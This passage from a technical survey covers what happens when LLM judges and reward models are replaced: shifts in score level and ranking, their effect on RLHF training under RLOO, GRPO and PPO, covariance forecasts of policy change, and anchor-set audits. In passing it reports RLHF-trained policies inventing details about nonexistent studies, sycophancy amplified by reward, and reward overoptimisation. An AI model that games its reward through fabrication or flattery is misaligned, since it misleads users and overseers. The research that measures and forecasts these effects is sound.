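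Zhang and Yang found that newer judges are not always stricter, contrary to a common assumption. The Qwen results alone show this, and two pairs of hosted models also shifted in opposite directions. On the reference set, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its smaller one. On the pool, the GPT shift grew to 0.73 SD, and for a third of the proposals one version gave a passing score and the other did not. Zhang and Yang propose an audit that uses a reference set of this size and needs about 200 calls, but such an audit can show the direction of a shift and still give a wrong estimate of its size.

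### Giving both versions the same information

A newer model may score differently because its training data contains more information. For example, the data may include later papers which show that a proposal isn't novel. If so, giving both versions the same facts should bring their scores closer together.

Zhang and Yang had a separate model write a packet of five or six facts about each proposal, such as which algorithm it modifies and which datasets it uses. To check whether the facts themselves mattered, they also made placebo packets of general statements about the research area. On the 80 proposals used to test Qwen, the gap between versions was 0.32 SD without a packet, 0.24 with the real facts and 0.15 with the placebo. On the 48 used to test Gemma, the figures were 0.26, 0.23 and 0.15. The placebo closed more of the gap than the real facts did, so the small effect seems to come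 from adding a packet of text rather than from its content.

Facts written by experts might still help, despite this result. The published examples of real facts mostly restate the proposal, which both versions could already read. The packets also covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers identified, because the researchers deliberately filtered out evaluative statements. A second kind of packet, which listed possible defects, covered 29% and narrowed the gap for Qwen, but the result did not replicate on Mistral.

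The explanations given with the scores suggest why shared facts made so little difference. Another language model compared the two versions' explanations for each proposal whose score had moved by at least a point. For Qwen, the versions gave substantially the same assessment but a different number in 46% of cases. That share was only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral, and in most of their remaining cases the two versions named different defects. Those differences are hard to reconcile with the mathematical model, which assumes that both versions assess each criterion identically and differ only in how they combine the results.

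Stronger evidence comes from peer review. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had language models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 lowered the share of papers rated 3 or 4 out of 4, the accepting side of the scale, by 52 percentage points on 183 randomly chosen submissions. Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Hydrogen lowered it by 53 percentage points on 60 submissions. These drops look large partly because the models gave almost every paper a 2 or a 3, so a one-point change in rating was usually enough to move a paper from one side of the scale to the other. The ranking of papers changed less. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' estimates of where each paper stood among all submissions correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the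 same version.

Telling the models how strict to be didn't help either. When Guo told them that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked for ratings to match, Opus 4.6 gave accepting ratings to 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 to 12%.

Guo then removed the ratings and recommendations from the reviews and had each version of Opus rate both versions' critiques of the same papers. On average, the critiques by Opus 5.5 led to an accept share 35 points lower than those by Opus 4.6. A third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the same difference, and 24 points of it remained after the critiques were rewritten to keep each technical point but drop the evaluative wording. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, and GPT-6.1 Sol found that the paper's text supported most of the weaknesses on both lists. Much of the new strictness therefore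 came from raising more objections rather than scoring the same objections lower.

### Changes that agreement statistics miss

A team can also check a new judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) did this on four datasets in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On three of the datasets, the judge chooses the better of two responses. They compared Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7.

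Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a difference that survived correction for multiple testing, both between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B. Accuracy rose from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, and rose by less on Chatbot Arena, a collection of ordinary users' preferences. Above 4B, Qwen3 models showed no reliable gain from one size to the next. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the pairwise datasets, and none of those differences was statistically reliable.

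Similar accuracy does not show that the MiniMax judges were interchangeable. Two judges that each choose correctly on 75% of pairs can disagree on up to half of them if they make their mistakes on different pairs. MiniMax-M2.7 also changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the researchers changed only the order of the two responses, so a two-point difference in accuracy is small compared with the judge's sensitivity to response order.

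In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli examined the level of the scores as well as their agreement with human marks. Twelve judges, including five pairs of successive models, each marked 977 Portuguese practice essays three times on the 1,000-point scale of ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The table shows the change in average score and two measures of agreement with the human marks. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

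| Replacement | Average score | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

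All five shifts in average score were larger than chance would explain. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups, its average score would appear to fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human marks.

Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", meaning that a new version would score more strictly or more leniently than the old one while its weighted kappa stayed within 0.02 of the old value. The data contradicted this prediction. None of the five pairs passed the equivalence test, and for four of them the interval for the change in kappa excluded zero.

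But weighted kappa depends partly on the level of the scores. A judge that marks everyone too low will disagree with the human marks even if it ranks the essays well, so a shift in level can move kappa by itself. A uniform shift in level doesn't affect correlation, which changed by at most 0.03 in any pair. A team that tracked only correlation would have seen Sonnet 4.6 as slightly better than 4.5 and missed the 133-point drop. The prediction of silent drift was wrong for kappa but fits the correlation results fairly well.

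Sunkavalli reached all twelve judges through one hosting service, so these shifts may include changes in the software that runs the models as well as in their weights. Using the same model identifier each time doesn't remove this problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a hosted model's behaviour changed between June and August, although the vendor documents its identifier as a fixed snapshot. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same. Only Zhang and Yang's three open-weight pairs avoid this uncertainty.

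### How much carries over to scalar reward models

The sizes of these shifts in judges' scores don't carry over to scalar reward models. A judge's mark out of 1,000 comes with a rubric that defines what the number should mean, so a drop of 133 points is an error, or at least a change of standard. A scalar reward model trained on comparisons has no such rubric, so its scores could all drop by 133 points without changing any preference. Expressing the shift in standard deviations doesn't solve this, because the spread of scores across prompts also depends on the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt.

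Those constants also make changes in order harder to interpret. Zhang and Yang's model has one constant per version, not one per prompt. In their experiment and in those of Guo and Sunkavalli, each item is a separate text, so a ranking of the items compares scores across prompts. With scalar reward models, such a ranking can change even when the preferences don't. Learning whether training would push the policy in a new direction requires comparing several responses to the same prompt. The pairwise tests by Yang and colleagues come closer to this, but they report accuracy, not how often successive judges reverse each other's choices.

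A collapse like Mistral's seems less likely in a scalar reward model. Judges write their score as text and tend to reuse a few round numbers, while a scalar model outputs a continuous value and rarely produces an exact tie. Training also discourages a collapse, because the Bradley–Terry loss stays at 0.69 as long as the model gives both responses in a pair the same score. But the model may still fail to separate responses unlike those in its training data, and very small margins would be nearly as uninformative as ties.

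Training can also widen a narrow range of scores. *RewardVerse* (2026) compares a video reward model with the general model it started from. Although the method optimised only the margins, training raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.46 to 1.33 and reduced their average error from 0.61 too high to 0.16 too high. This compares a model before and after training, not two releases, but it shows that the level and spread of scores can change a lot even when training optimises neither directly.

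Changes in how responses are ranked are the most likely to carry over to scalar reward models. Reward models that differ only in their random seeds already choose different responses from the same set, and a new release usually changes the data or the base model too. Versions of a scalar model should also be easier to compare than versions of a judge, because scalar models don't sample their answers. Rerunning a judge can change a quarter or more of the responses it selects, while rerunning a scalar model on the same text mostly affects pairs that were almost tied.

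## What happens to a policy when its reward model is replaced?

A reward model affects the policy only through training updates. Most algorithms discard part of the score before computing an update, so adding ten points to every score often makes no difference. But raising only the scores of long answers, even by a few tenths of a point, can noticeably change what the policy writes.

### Offset and scale in theory

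*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change which policy is best under the KL-penalised objective, even if the constant differs between prompts. So if a new reward model differs from the old one only by such shifts, the best policy stays the same.

Changing the scale of the scores changes the best policy. That policy weights the starting model's probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/λ), where λ is the KL penalty coefficient, so multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing λ by c. Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often, their scores are 2 and 1, and λ is 1. The best policy writes the higher-scoring response e¹, or about 2.7, times as often as the other. If the scores double to 4 and 2, or λ falls to 0.5, the ratio becomes e², or about 7.4. Switching to a reward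 model with score margins twice as wide while keeping the same λ therefore has the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

Training usually stops well short of this optimum. At λ = 0.005, a margin of only 0.1 would multiply the odds of the better response by e²⁰, about 485 million. A few hundred updates don't move a policy that far, so the practical effect of a new scale depends on how the algorithm turns scores into updates.

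### The scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 under two algorithms

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) proposed REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) as a simpler alternative to PPO. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the average score of the others. The advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response. For scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first response's advantage is 1 − (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = −2.

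*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) the workhorse for training reasoning. GRPO calculates each advantage by subtracting the average of the whole group from the score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the first advantage is −1.34.

| Scores | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
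|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 11, 12, 13, 14 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | −4, −1.33, 1.33, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Adding 10 to every score changes nothing under either algorithm. Doubling the scores doubles the advantages under RLOO and leaves them unchanged under GRPO.

The algorithms also treat the KL penalty differently. RLOO subtracts the penalty from the score before it compares responses, so larger scores make the penalty relatively smaller. GRPO usually keeps the penalty as a separate term in the loss, as Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, though many teams that train reasoning models omit the penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that dividing scores by their standard deviation σ has the same effect as multiplying the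 KL coefficient λ by σ. If a new reward model doubles every score, σ also doubles, so the penalty keeps the same strength relative to the scores.

Because GRPO ignores the scale of the scores, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 4. When responses score that close together, retraining the reward model on the same data in a different order can be enough to change which one scores highest. GRPO may therefore train just as strongly on a small difference that the next version reverses as it would on a large one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes the division by the standard deviation, so scale matters again.

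PPO compares scores with those predicted by a second network, the value function, which learns during training. If a new reward model scores everything ten points higher, every response will seem far better than expected until the value function adjusts. *RHyVE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, considers resetting the value function when the reward changes, or using the old one to smooth the change. It treats the choice as a trade-off between stability and retaining what the policy has learned.

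A new version can also slow training by giving the policy's likely responses nearly the same score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a lower limit on the time it takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount when training on the plain KL-penalised objective, without GRPO's division. The limit is proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so with everything else equal, a thousandth of the variance makes the limit ten times as high. The same limit applies to raising true quality as well as the reward model's own score.

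A perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one. Rescaling can't fully solve this, because a reward model may score good responses far above bad ones but give nearly equal scores to the responses a particular policy tends to write. It may therefore work well for one policy and poorly for another. Experiments by Razin and colleagues supported the theory, using models of up to 8 billion parameters and scores normalised to remove differences in scale.

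### Where constants still matter

Some training methods contain a fixed cut-off, whose effect depends on the level of the scores. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested an audit that replaces a response's score with a stricter one whenever the main reward model's score exceeds a second reward model's by more than a set amount. They chose the amount so that the audit would catch 5% of the initial policy's responses. Replacing the main reward model with one that scores everything higher, without standardising the new scores, would make the audit catch far more than 5%.

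Constants also matter when an algorithm normalises scores across prompts, as *REINFORCE++* (2025) does over the whole training batch. In the earlier example with two prompts, version 1 gave the four responses scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and version 2 gave them −1, −2, 4 and 3. Every margin within a prompt is 1 under both versions, but the standard deviation of the four scores is 1.12 under version 1 and 2.55 under version 2. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the margin to 0.89 under version 1 and 0.39 under version 2, so version 2 gives a weaker training signal from identical preferences.

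Subtracting the batch average also gives both responses to one prompt positive advantages and both responses to the other negative ones. This mostly adds noise, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to one, so pushing them all up equally has no effect on average. Subtracting each prompt's own average first would remove the constants and fix both problems.

Many teams add several rewards together, which makes the scale of each reward matter even under GRPO. Suppose response A scores 2 for quality and 0 on a safety check, while response B scores 1.4 and 1. B has the higher total, 2.4 to 2. If a new quality model doubles its scores, A has the higher total, 4 to 3.8, although both rewards still rank the responses as before. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) handles mismatched scales by measuring each reward on samples from the starting policy and fixing the normalisation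 before GRPO begins. A team that later replaces one of the reward models needs to repeat the measurement for the new model.

A progress chart will jump on the day the reward model is replaced, even if the old and new versions would produce identical updates to the policy.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

If the new reward model ranks responses differently, the policy can behave very differently, and test accuracy may not predict this. Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters, built on Qwen and Llama, against either a Qwen-based or a Llama-based reward model. Both reward models learned from the same pool of comparisons and reached 79.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons. The researchers then asked the policies about studies, laws, novels and companies that don't exist, and separately asked them ordinary factual questions.

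| | Before RLHF | Qwen reward model | Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy invents details | 83% | 97% | 17% |
| Llama policy invents details | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen policy leaves factual questions unanswered | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| Llama policy leaves factual questions unanswered | 21% | 10% | 98% |

Policies trained against the Llama reward model typically explained how to look the answer up. A team that switched from one reward model to the other would exchange one fault for another. These were separate runs from the same starting points, so they don't show how quickly a policy would change if the reward model were switched in the middle of training.

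The scores on responses that the policies wrote before RLHF could have served as a warning. On those responses, the Qwen reward model scored invented details above honest uncertainty by 0.46 standard deviations for one policy and 0.73 for the other. The Llama reward model gave invented details no such advantage on the Qwen policy's responses.

### Forecasting the change from the scores

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, the same group (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of comparison into a forecast. They score the current policy's responses with the old and new reward models, then calculate the covariance between a feature of the responses, such as length, and the change in score.

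Suppose four responses to a prompt have lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and the new version changes their scores by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The average length is 250 and the average change is 0.15. For each response, multiply its distance from the average length by its distance from the average change:

(−150)(−0.15) + (−50)(−0.05) + (50)(0.05) + (150)(0.15) = 50

Dividing by four gives a covariance of 12.5, which is positive, so length should rise compared with continued training on the old version. Adding 5 to every new score would leave the covariance at 12.5. If the changes were 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.3 instead, the covariance would be zero and the forecast would be no change in length. The researchers repeat the calculation for many prompts and average the results, so differences between prompts don't affect the result.

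The forecast follows from the effect of a small update, which multiplies the probability of each response by roughly e^(η × score), where η is the step size. This changes a feature's average by about η times its covariance with the score. Subtracting the effect of the old scores from that of the new ones leaves η times the feature's covariance with the change in score.

Large changes need a more precise calculation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact change in a behaviour between the starting policy and the KL-penalised optimum. This change depends on the behaviour's covariance with e^(r/λ), which gives far more weight to very high scores than r does.

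For example, suppose half of a policy's responses flatter the user. One in ten of the flattering responses scores 5 and the rest score 0, while every honest response scores 1. Flattering responses average only 0.5, so the simple covariance predicts less flattery. At λ = 10, the flattering share does fall, to 49%. At λ = 1, the few responses that score 5 become much more common, and the flattering share rises to 85%. Shapira and colleagues also show that a behaviour hardly changes if the starting policy almost always or almost never produces it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that optimising a faulty reward can make a policy jump to a different kind of behaviour, which a forecast based on small steps would miss.

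### Testing the forecast

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the forecast only on a small policy (1.7 billion parameters), with reward models mostly of the same size and prompts from one public dataset. Their gold reward is the average of two larger Skywork reward models, so it is only a proxy for human judgement. They trained with RLOO at λ = 0.005.

The researchers wanted to change the reward model's preferences by known amounts. They took a response and deleted one feature, such as its headers and bold text, while keeping every other character. The original reward model's margin between the two texts implies a probability that the full text is better. The researchers shifted this margin by up to four points and retrained the reward model on many such pairs, using the resulting probabilities as labels. If the original model scored the two texts equally, a shift of four changes the label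 from 50% to 98%.

They made eight edited reward models this way, each with some combination of higher or lower scores for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of outside resources. A ninth, the placebo, was retrained on the same pairs with the original model's own margins as labels. This retraining made no deliberate change, so comparing the edited models with the placebo separates the effect of an edit from the effect of retraining.

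The researchers took six policies already trained for 600 steps against the original reward model and trained each for 50 more against the placebo. They then trained a separate copy of each policy against each of the nine reward models for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs. Before starting these runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy, scored the responses with every reward model, and finalized their forecasts.

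The researchers excluded two of the edits, under a rule they had set beforehand, because 48% and 30% of responses reached the length limit. Across the other six edits, the forecast had the same sign for all six policies in 20 cases, and it got the direction right in all 20. By steps 160 to 200, it explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length, measured in standard deviations relative to the placebo. Including the two excluded edits gives 83%, so excluding them didn't inflate the result. But the researchers fitted one multiplier for each feature to these same runs, so the forecast itself supplied only the directions and relative sizes of the changes.

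A more obvious forecast, based on how much deleting a feature lowers the score, did worse and explained only 50% of the change. For length it explained 7%, compared with 84% for the covariance. When an edit raised the score for headers, longer responses that contained headers also scored higher, which the deletion test doesn't detect. The test also treats features as independent when they are not. Removing headers and bold text lowered a response's score by 0.17 standard deviations and removing list markers lowered it by 0.03, but removing all three lowered it by 0.49.

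The advantage over this simpler method was smaller in a repeat on three of the policies, where the covariance explained 66% and the deletion method 59%. With GRPO, also on three policies, the covariance explained 75% and the deletion method 55%. Because GRPO ignores the scale of the scores, the researchers divided each score by its standard deviation within the prompt before calculating the covariance.

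The test most relevant to teams that replace reward models used three real upgrades. Starting from three of the policies, the researchers either continued training with the original reward model, which had learned from 3,000 comparisons, or switched to one of three replacements: two Qwen models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and a Llama model trained on 20,000. They kept the multipliers from the earlier runs, so this time they also forecast the overall size of the change. Where the forecast agreed across policies, it got all seven directions right. It explained 66% of the change, or 74% when the researchers later added the other three policies. The clearest error was for the Llama upgrade, after which the policy added more than three times as many headers as forecast.

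All three upgrades raised the gold reward and made responses longer and more heavily formatted. A team that saw only the longer answers might have suspected that the new reward model was biased toward length.

The researchers also checked how closely training follows the formula for the optimum. They varied λ and measured how much formatting the policy added after the reward model was edited to reward formatting. According to the formula, quadrupling λ should cut the final change to a quarter. Raising λ from 0.0025 to 0.01 cut it only to about half, from 7.4 to 3.9 elements per response, and barely affected how fast the policy changed at first. Under RLOO, doubling the scores would be expected to speed up this early change, so multiplying the scores is equivalent to dividing λ by the same factor at the optimum, but not early in a run.

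### When the forecast fails

The same method can forecast quality. A widening gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward is a sign of overoptimisation, and the covariance of that gap with the change in score predicts whether the new version should widen it. The researchers always used the original reward model's score to calculate the gap, so a new version couldn't change the measurement. They ranked the six edits by forecast and compared that ranking with the observed one using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

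| | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Six edits, RLOO | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| Six edits, RLOO, equal spread of scores | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Six edits, GRPO | 0.89 | −0.83 |
| Three real upgrades, RLOO | Same order | Same order |

The forecast for the edits was almost perfect at first but later worse than having no forecast. The edit that narrowed the gap most in the first 30 steps, by 0.03 standard deviations, had widened it most by the end, by 0.23. A short trial run would have been just as misleading as the forecast, because the observed ranking of the edits reversed. The early differences between edits were also very small.

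Six edits is a small sample, but the reversal occurred for every policy in all three batches. The real upgrades are more encouraging. The gap narrowed and the gold reward rose under all three, as forecast, and the 80,000-comparison model still had the largest effect at step 200. But because there were only three upgrades, their unchanged order is weak evidence that upgrades in general are safe from reversal.

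Differences in scale don't explain the reversal. Some edited models had up to 1.56 times the placebo's spread of scores, which acts like a higher learning rate under RLOO. But the ranking still reversed after the three widest spreads were equalised. This change cut those three edits' average growth in length relative to the placebo from 134 to 68 tokens, partly because the placebo's own responses were longer in the repeat.

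The researchers favor the explanation that some edits moved the policy much further from its starting point, especially edits that lowered the score for headers, which the policy was already using heavily. In a follow-up with equal increases and decreases in the score for formatting, policies did move further after the decreases. But the gold reward did not fall as the distance grew, which it should have done if distance were the whole cause.

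The incentive also changed during training. When the researchers recalculated the covariance after 400 steps of the follow-up, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at λ = 0.02. At λ = 0.005 it had reversed, and the incentive to use formatting was now stronger under the reward model that gave formatting a lower score than under the placebo. They don't know why. They recommend sampling fresh responses at a checkpoint and repeating the calculation, which requires a round of scoring, whereas the 54 main runs took about 770 GPU-hours.

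## How can a new version be checked against the old one?

A team can compare two reward models before the new one affects the policy, because scoring a few thousand responses takes far less computing than training a policy on them. Both versions need to score the same responses, and the scores already in the logs don't meet this requirement because the old version scored older responses. Researchers call a fixed collection kept for this purpose an anchor set.

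### Building the anchor set

Each prompt in the set needs several responses, because a scalar reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and a change in that constant could look like a change in preferences. Comparing responses to the same prompt cancels the constant. Four responses to a prompt give six pairs, so 200 prompts give 1,200 comparisons.

The anchor set should include responses from older policies as well as the current one. Reward models that differ only in their random seeds disagree more about responses a policy writes late in training, so a set with only old responses would make two versions look more alike than they are. The set should also be chosen to include both good and flawed responses. When Zhang and Yang drew sets of eight anchors at random, 62% of the sets had too few good or too few flawed responses to check whether the judge could tell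 them apart.

Scores can show where two versions disagree but not which is right, so people need to label part of the set. Labels are most useful on pairs that the versions rank in opposite orders, because on any other pair both versions are right or both are wrong. If annotators judge 60 such pairs and agree with the new version on 40, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a fair coin would land heads at least 40 times in 60 flips less than 1% of the time.

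Developers must keep the anchor responses out of all training. A version trained on them would score them more accurately than new responses, so the comparison would make it look better than it is. Developers can add responses as the policy changes, but they should keep the old ones so that later versions can still be compared with earlier ones.

### Estimating the noise

LLM judges sample their answers, so scores can differ between runs even when the version hasn't changed. A team can measure this noise by having the same judge score the anchors twice. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, two passes by the same version gave a Kendall's τ of 0.68 to 0.82 for five of the six open-weight judges, but only 0.34 for Mistral-Small 3.1. The τ between the two Qwen versions was 0.61, compared with about 0.7 between reruns of either version alone, so much of the reordering between versions may be sampling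 noise.

Rescoring barely changes a scalar reward model's output. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescored responses with three reward models, using a different type of GPU and higher numerical precision. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or more.

Retraining makes a much larger difference. The same researchers lost the weights of two reward models and retrained them with the recorded settings. The retrained models put only 81% to 85% of pairs of responses to the same prompt in the original order. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so this agreement corresponds to a τ of 0.62 to 0.70 if there are no ties. The models were small, with 1.7 billion parameters and fewer than 7,000 training comparisons, and larger ones may agree more closely.

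Scoring the same responses with both versions shows whether the versions differ. Retraining the old version with a new seed then shows whether that difference is larger than a change of seed would produce. A team needs both checks, because a change in how responses are ranked affects what the policy learns even if only the seed caused it.

### Reading the comparison

Suppose the old version scores five responses to one prompt 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Here are three possible results from a new version:

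| New scores | Change in mean | Kendall's τ | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | +2 | 1 | Origin change | Recalibrate |
| 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 0 | 0.2 | Order change | Rescore |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | +1 | Undefined, all tied | Loss of resolution | Withhold |

A team that looked at means first would worry most about the harmless case and miss the reordering entirely.

If the old scores were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the new ones are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, every margin between scores is the same as before. The team can subtract 2 from the new scores or raise its cut-offs by 2. If the training algorithm already subtracts each prompt's average score, policy training needs no correction.

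With 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, six of the ten pairs keep their order and four reverse, so τ is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. The response that was third is now the best. No formula can reliably reproduce changes like this from the old scores, so the team has to rescore old responses with the new version to compare them with new ones. Before doing that, the team should check that the new order matches the human labels better than the old one did, and keep the old version if it doesn't. If the new order is better, the covariance forecast can help predict what the policy will start to write.

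All five responses score 4, so none is above the average and the policy would learn nothing from this prompt. The team should withhold the version until it finds the cause.

Margins need checking as well as ranks. Scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 would also give a τ of 1, even though every margin had doubled.

A version can produce a few exact ties without having collapsed. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model to score 3,854 sets of five responses, and 11.5% of the sets contained an exact tie. Each set has ten pairs, so as few as one pair in 87 could have been tied. The ties were caused by the number format, bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant digits. It can represent steps of 1/16 between 8 and 16, but only steps of 1/4 between 32 and 64. Shifting all the scores upward can therefore create ties even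 if nothing else changes, unless the team computes the scores at higher precision.

Language-model judges often tie, giving two responses to the same prompt the same score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings per response from each of two Claude models, and 27% of same-prompt pairs still tied for one model and 36% for the other. A new version's tie rate is therefore better compared with the old version's than with zero.

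### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang turned the three diagnoses into an audit for LLM judges, meant to take about 200 calls. It uses their 48 reference proposals as anchors and asks three questions in order:

| Question | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge stopped telling items apart? | More than half the scores are identical, or the averages for clean and flawed items are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Do not deploy |
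| Has the order changed? | τ between the versions is lower than τ between two passes of either version | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the level changed? | More than 10% of items cross the pass mark | Convert the scores using the anchors |

They chose the thresholds by convention and wrote them down after seeing much of their data, so the match with their three open-weight pairs isn't a real test. They then fixed the thresholds and tested them on two pairs of hosted models, scoring each anchor three times with each version (288 calls per pair).

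GPT-5.5's average scores for clean and flawed proposals were 3.11 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.52 for GPT-5.4, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark. The separation was 1.78 for DeepSeek's smaller V4 model and 2.12 for the larger one, and 16.7% of the anchors crossed. In both cases the audit found that the judge worked but its scores needed converting, and Zhang and Yang reached the same conclusion when they later inspected the data.

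But these tests covered only the thresholds for separation and for crossing the pass mark, not the question about order. Single passes by the two GPT versions had a τ of 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for two passes by the same version. Under the audit's own rule, the right action was to rescore rather than convert. All three open-weight pairs also fail the order check, even Qwen, which Zhang and Yang class as mainly an origin change. Every replacement whose noise they measured has failed it, so how far τ falls below the noise level is more informative than whether it does.

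Anchors can also overstate a shift, as they did for Gemma. They understated it for GPT, where 33% of proposals in the pool crossed the pass mark, compared with 12.5% on the anchors. Because an anchor set is built to contain clean and flawed items, it isn't a random sample of what the judge will score. This makes it more useful for detecting a problem than for estimating its size.

The audit can be small when the result is clear. For Qwen and Gemma, 16 to 24 anchors with a fixed mix of clean and flawed items gave the same verdict as the full set at least 94% of the time. Identifying Mistral's collapse from the separation alone took at least 40 anchors, but 32 were always enough when the check also counted identical scores. For the GPT pair, whose result of 12.5% was close to the 10% threshold, smaller sets agreed with the full set only about 70% of the time. Zhang and Yang recommend a larger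 check in such cases.

For a scalar reward model, a natural substitute for counting identical scores is to measure the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt whose scores differ by no more than the amount that rescoring changes them.

### Converting old scores into new ones

Methods for putting two versions on one scale differ in what they can correct:

| Method | Corrects | Cannot correct |
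|---|---|---|
| Subtract one fixed constant | A shift shared by all scores | A different shift for each prompt; scale; order |
| Standardise: subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | A shared shift and a shared change of scale | A different shift for each prompt; order; lost resolution |
| Subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt | A different shift for each prompt | Scale; order within a prompt |
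| Monotone map: any conversion that keeps the order | Uneven stretching of the scale | Order; lost resolution |

Standardising the scores can make a loss of resolution harder to see. If nearly all the scores are the same, dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies the few differences, which may be mostly noise.

Zhang and Yang fitted several conversions on 40 anchors and used them to predict the new judge's scores on other proposals. The table gives the average error in points. Isotonic regression is a flexible monotone map, and quantile matching maps each old score to the new score at the same position in the ranking.

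| Conversion | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Fixed constant | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| Straight line | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.85 | 1.37 |
| Quantile matching | 0.87 | 1.33 |

The best conversion for Qwen reduced the error by less than 3%, and every conversion for Gemma increased it. This was partly because of the choice of anchors. Gemma 3 had given all its anchors scores between 6 and 8, so they provided almost no information about how to convert lower scores. A line fitted to 24 of them would convert an old score of 4 to −1.7.

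Better anchors help when both versions rank proposals in mostly the same order. A straight line fitted to 40 proposals drawn at random from the pool typically removed 76% of the average gap between the Qwen versions. For the Gemma versions, even a line fitted to 80 random proposals usually removed less than two thirds of the gap.

Converting scores between versions is more useful for a pass mark than for individual scores. On the GPT pool, an isotonic conversion fitted to the anchors cut the share of proposals that the two versions put on different sides of the pass mark from 33% to 19%. It couldn't change which proposals made the top 30%, because a monotone map keeps the old order.

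A team that can't rescore everything can convert the old scores and rescore only some items. Zhang and Yang simulated this with Qwen. Mixing unconverted old scores with some new ones reproduced 78% of the selection from full rescoring, and isotonic conversion raised this to 83%. A statistical model that combined both sets of scores reached 90% to 94% with 80 to 150 calls to the new judge. But the isotonic selection was closer to the best possible one by human reviewers' soundness ratings, so matching the new judge more closely didn't mean choosing better proposals.

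### Subtracting a reference response

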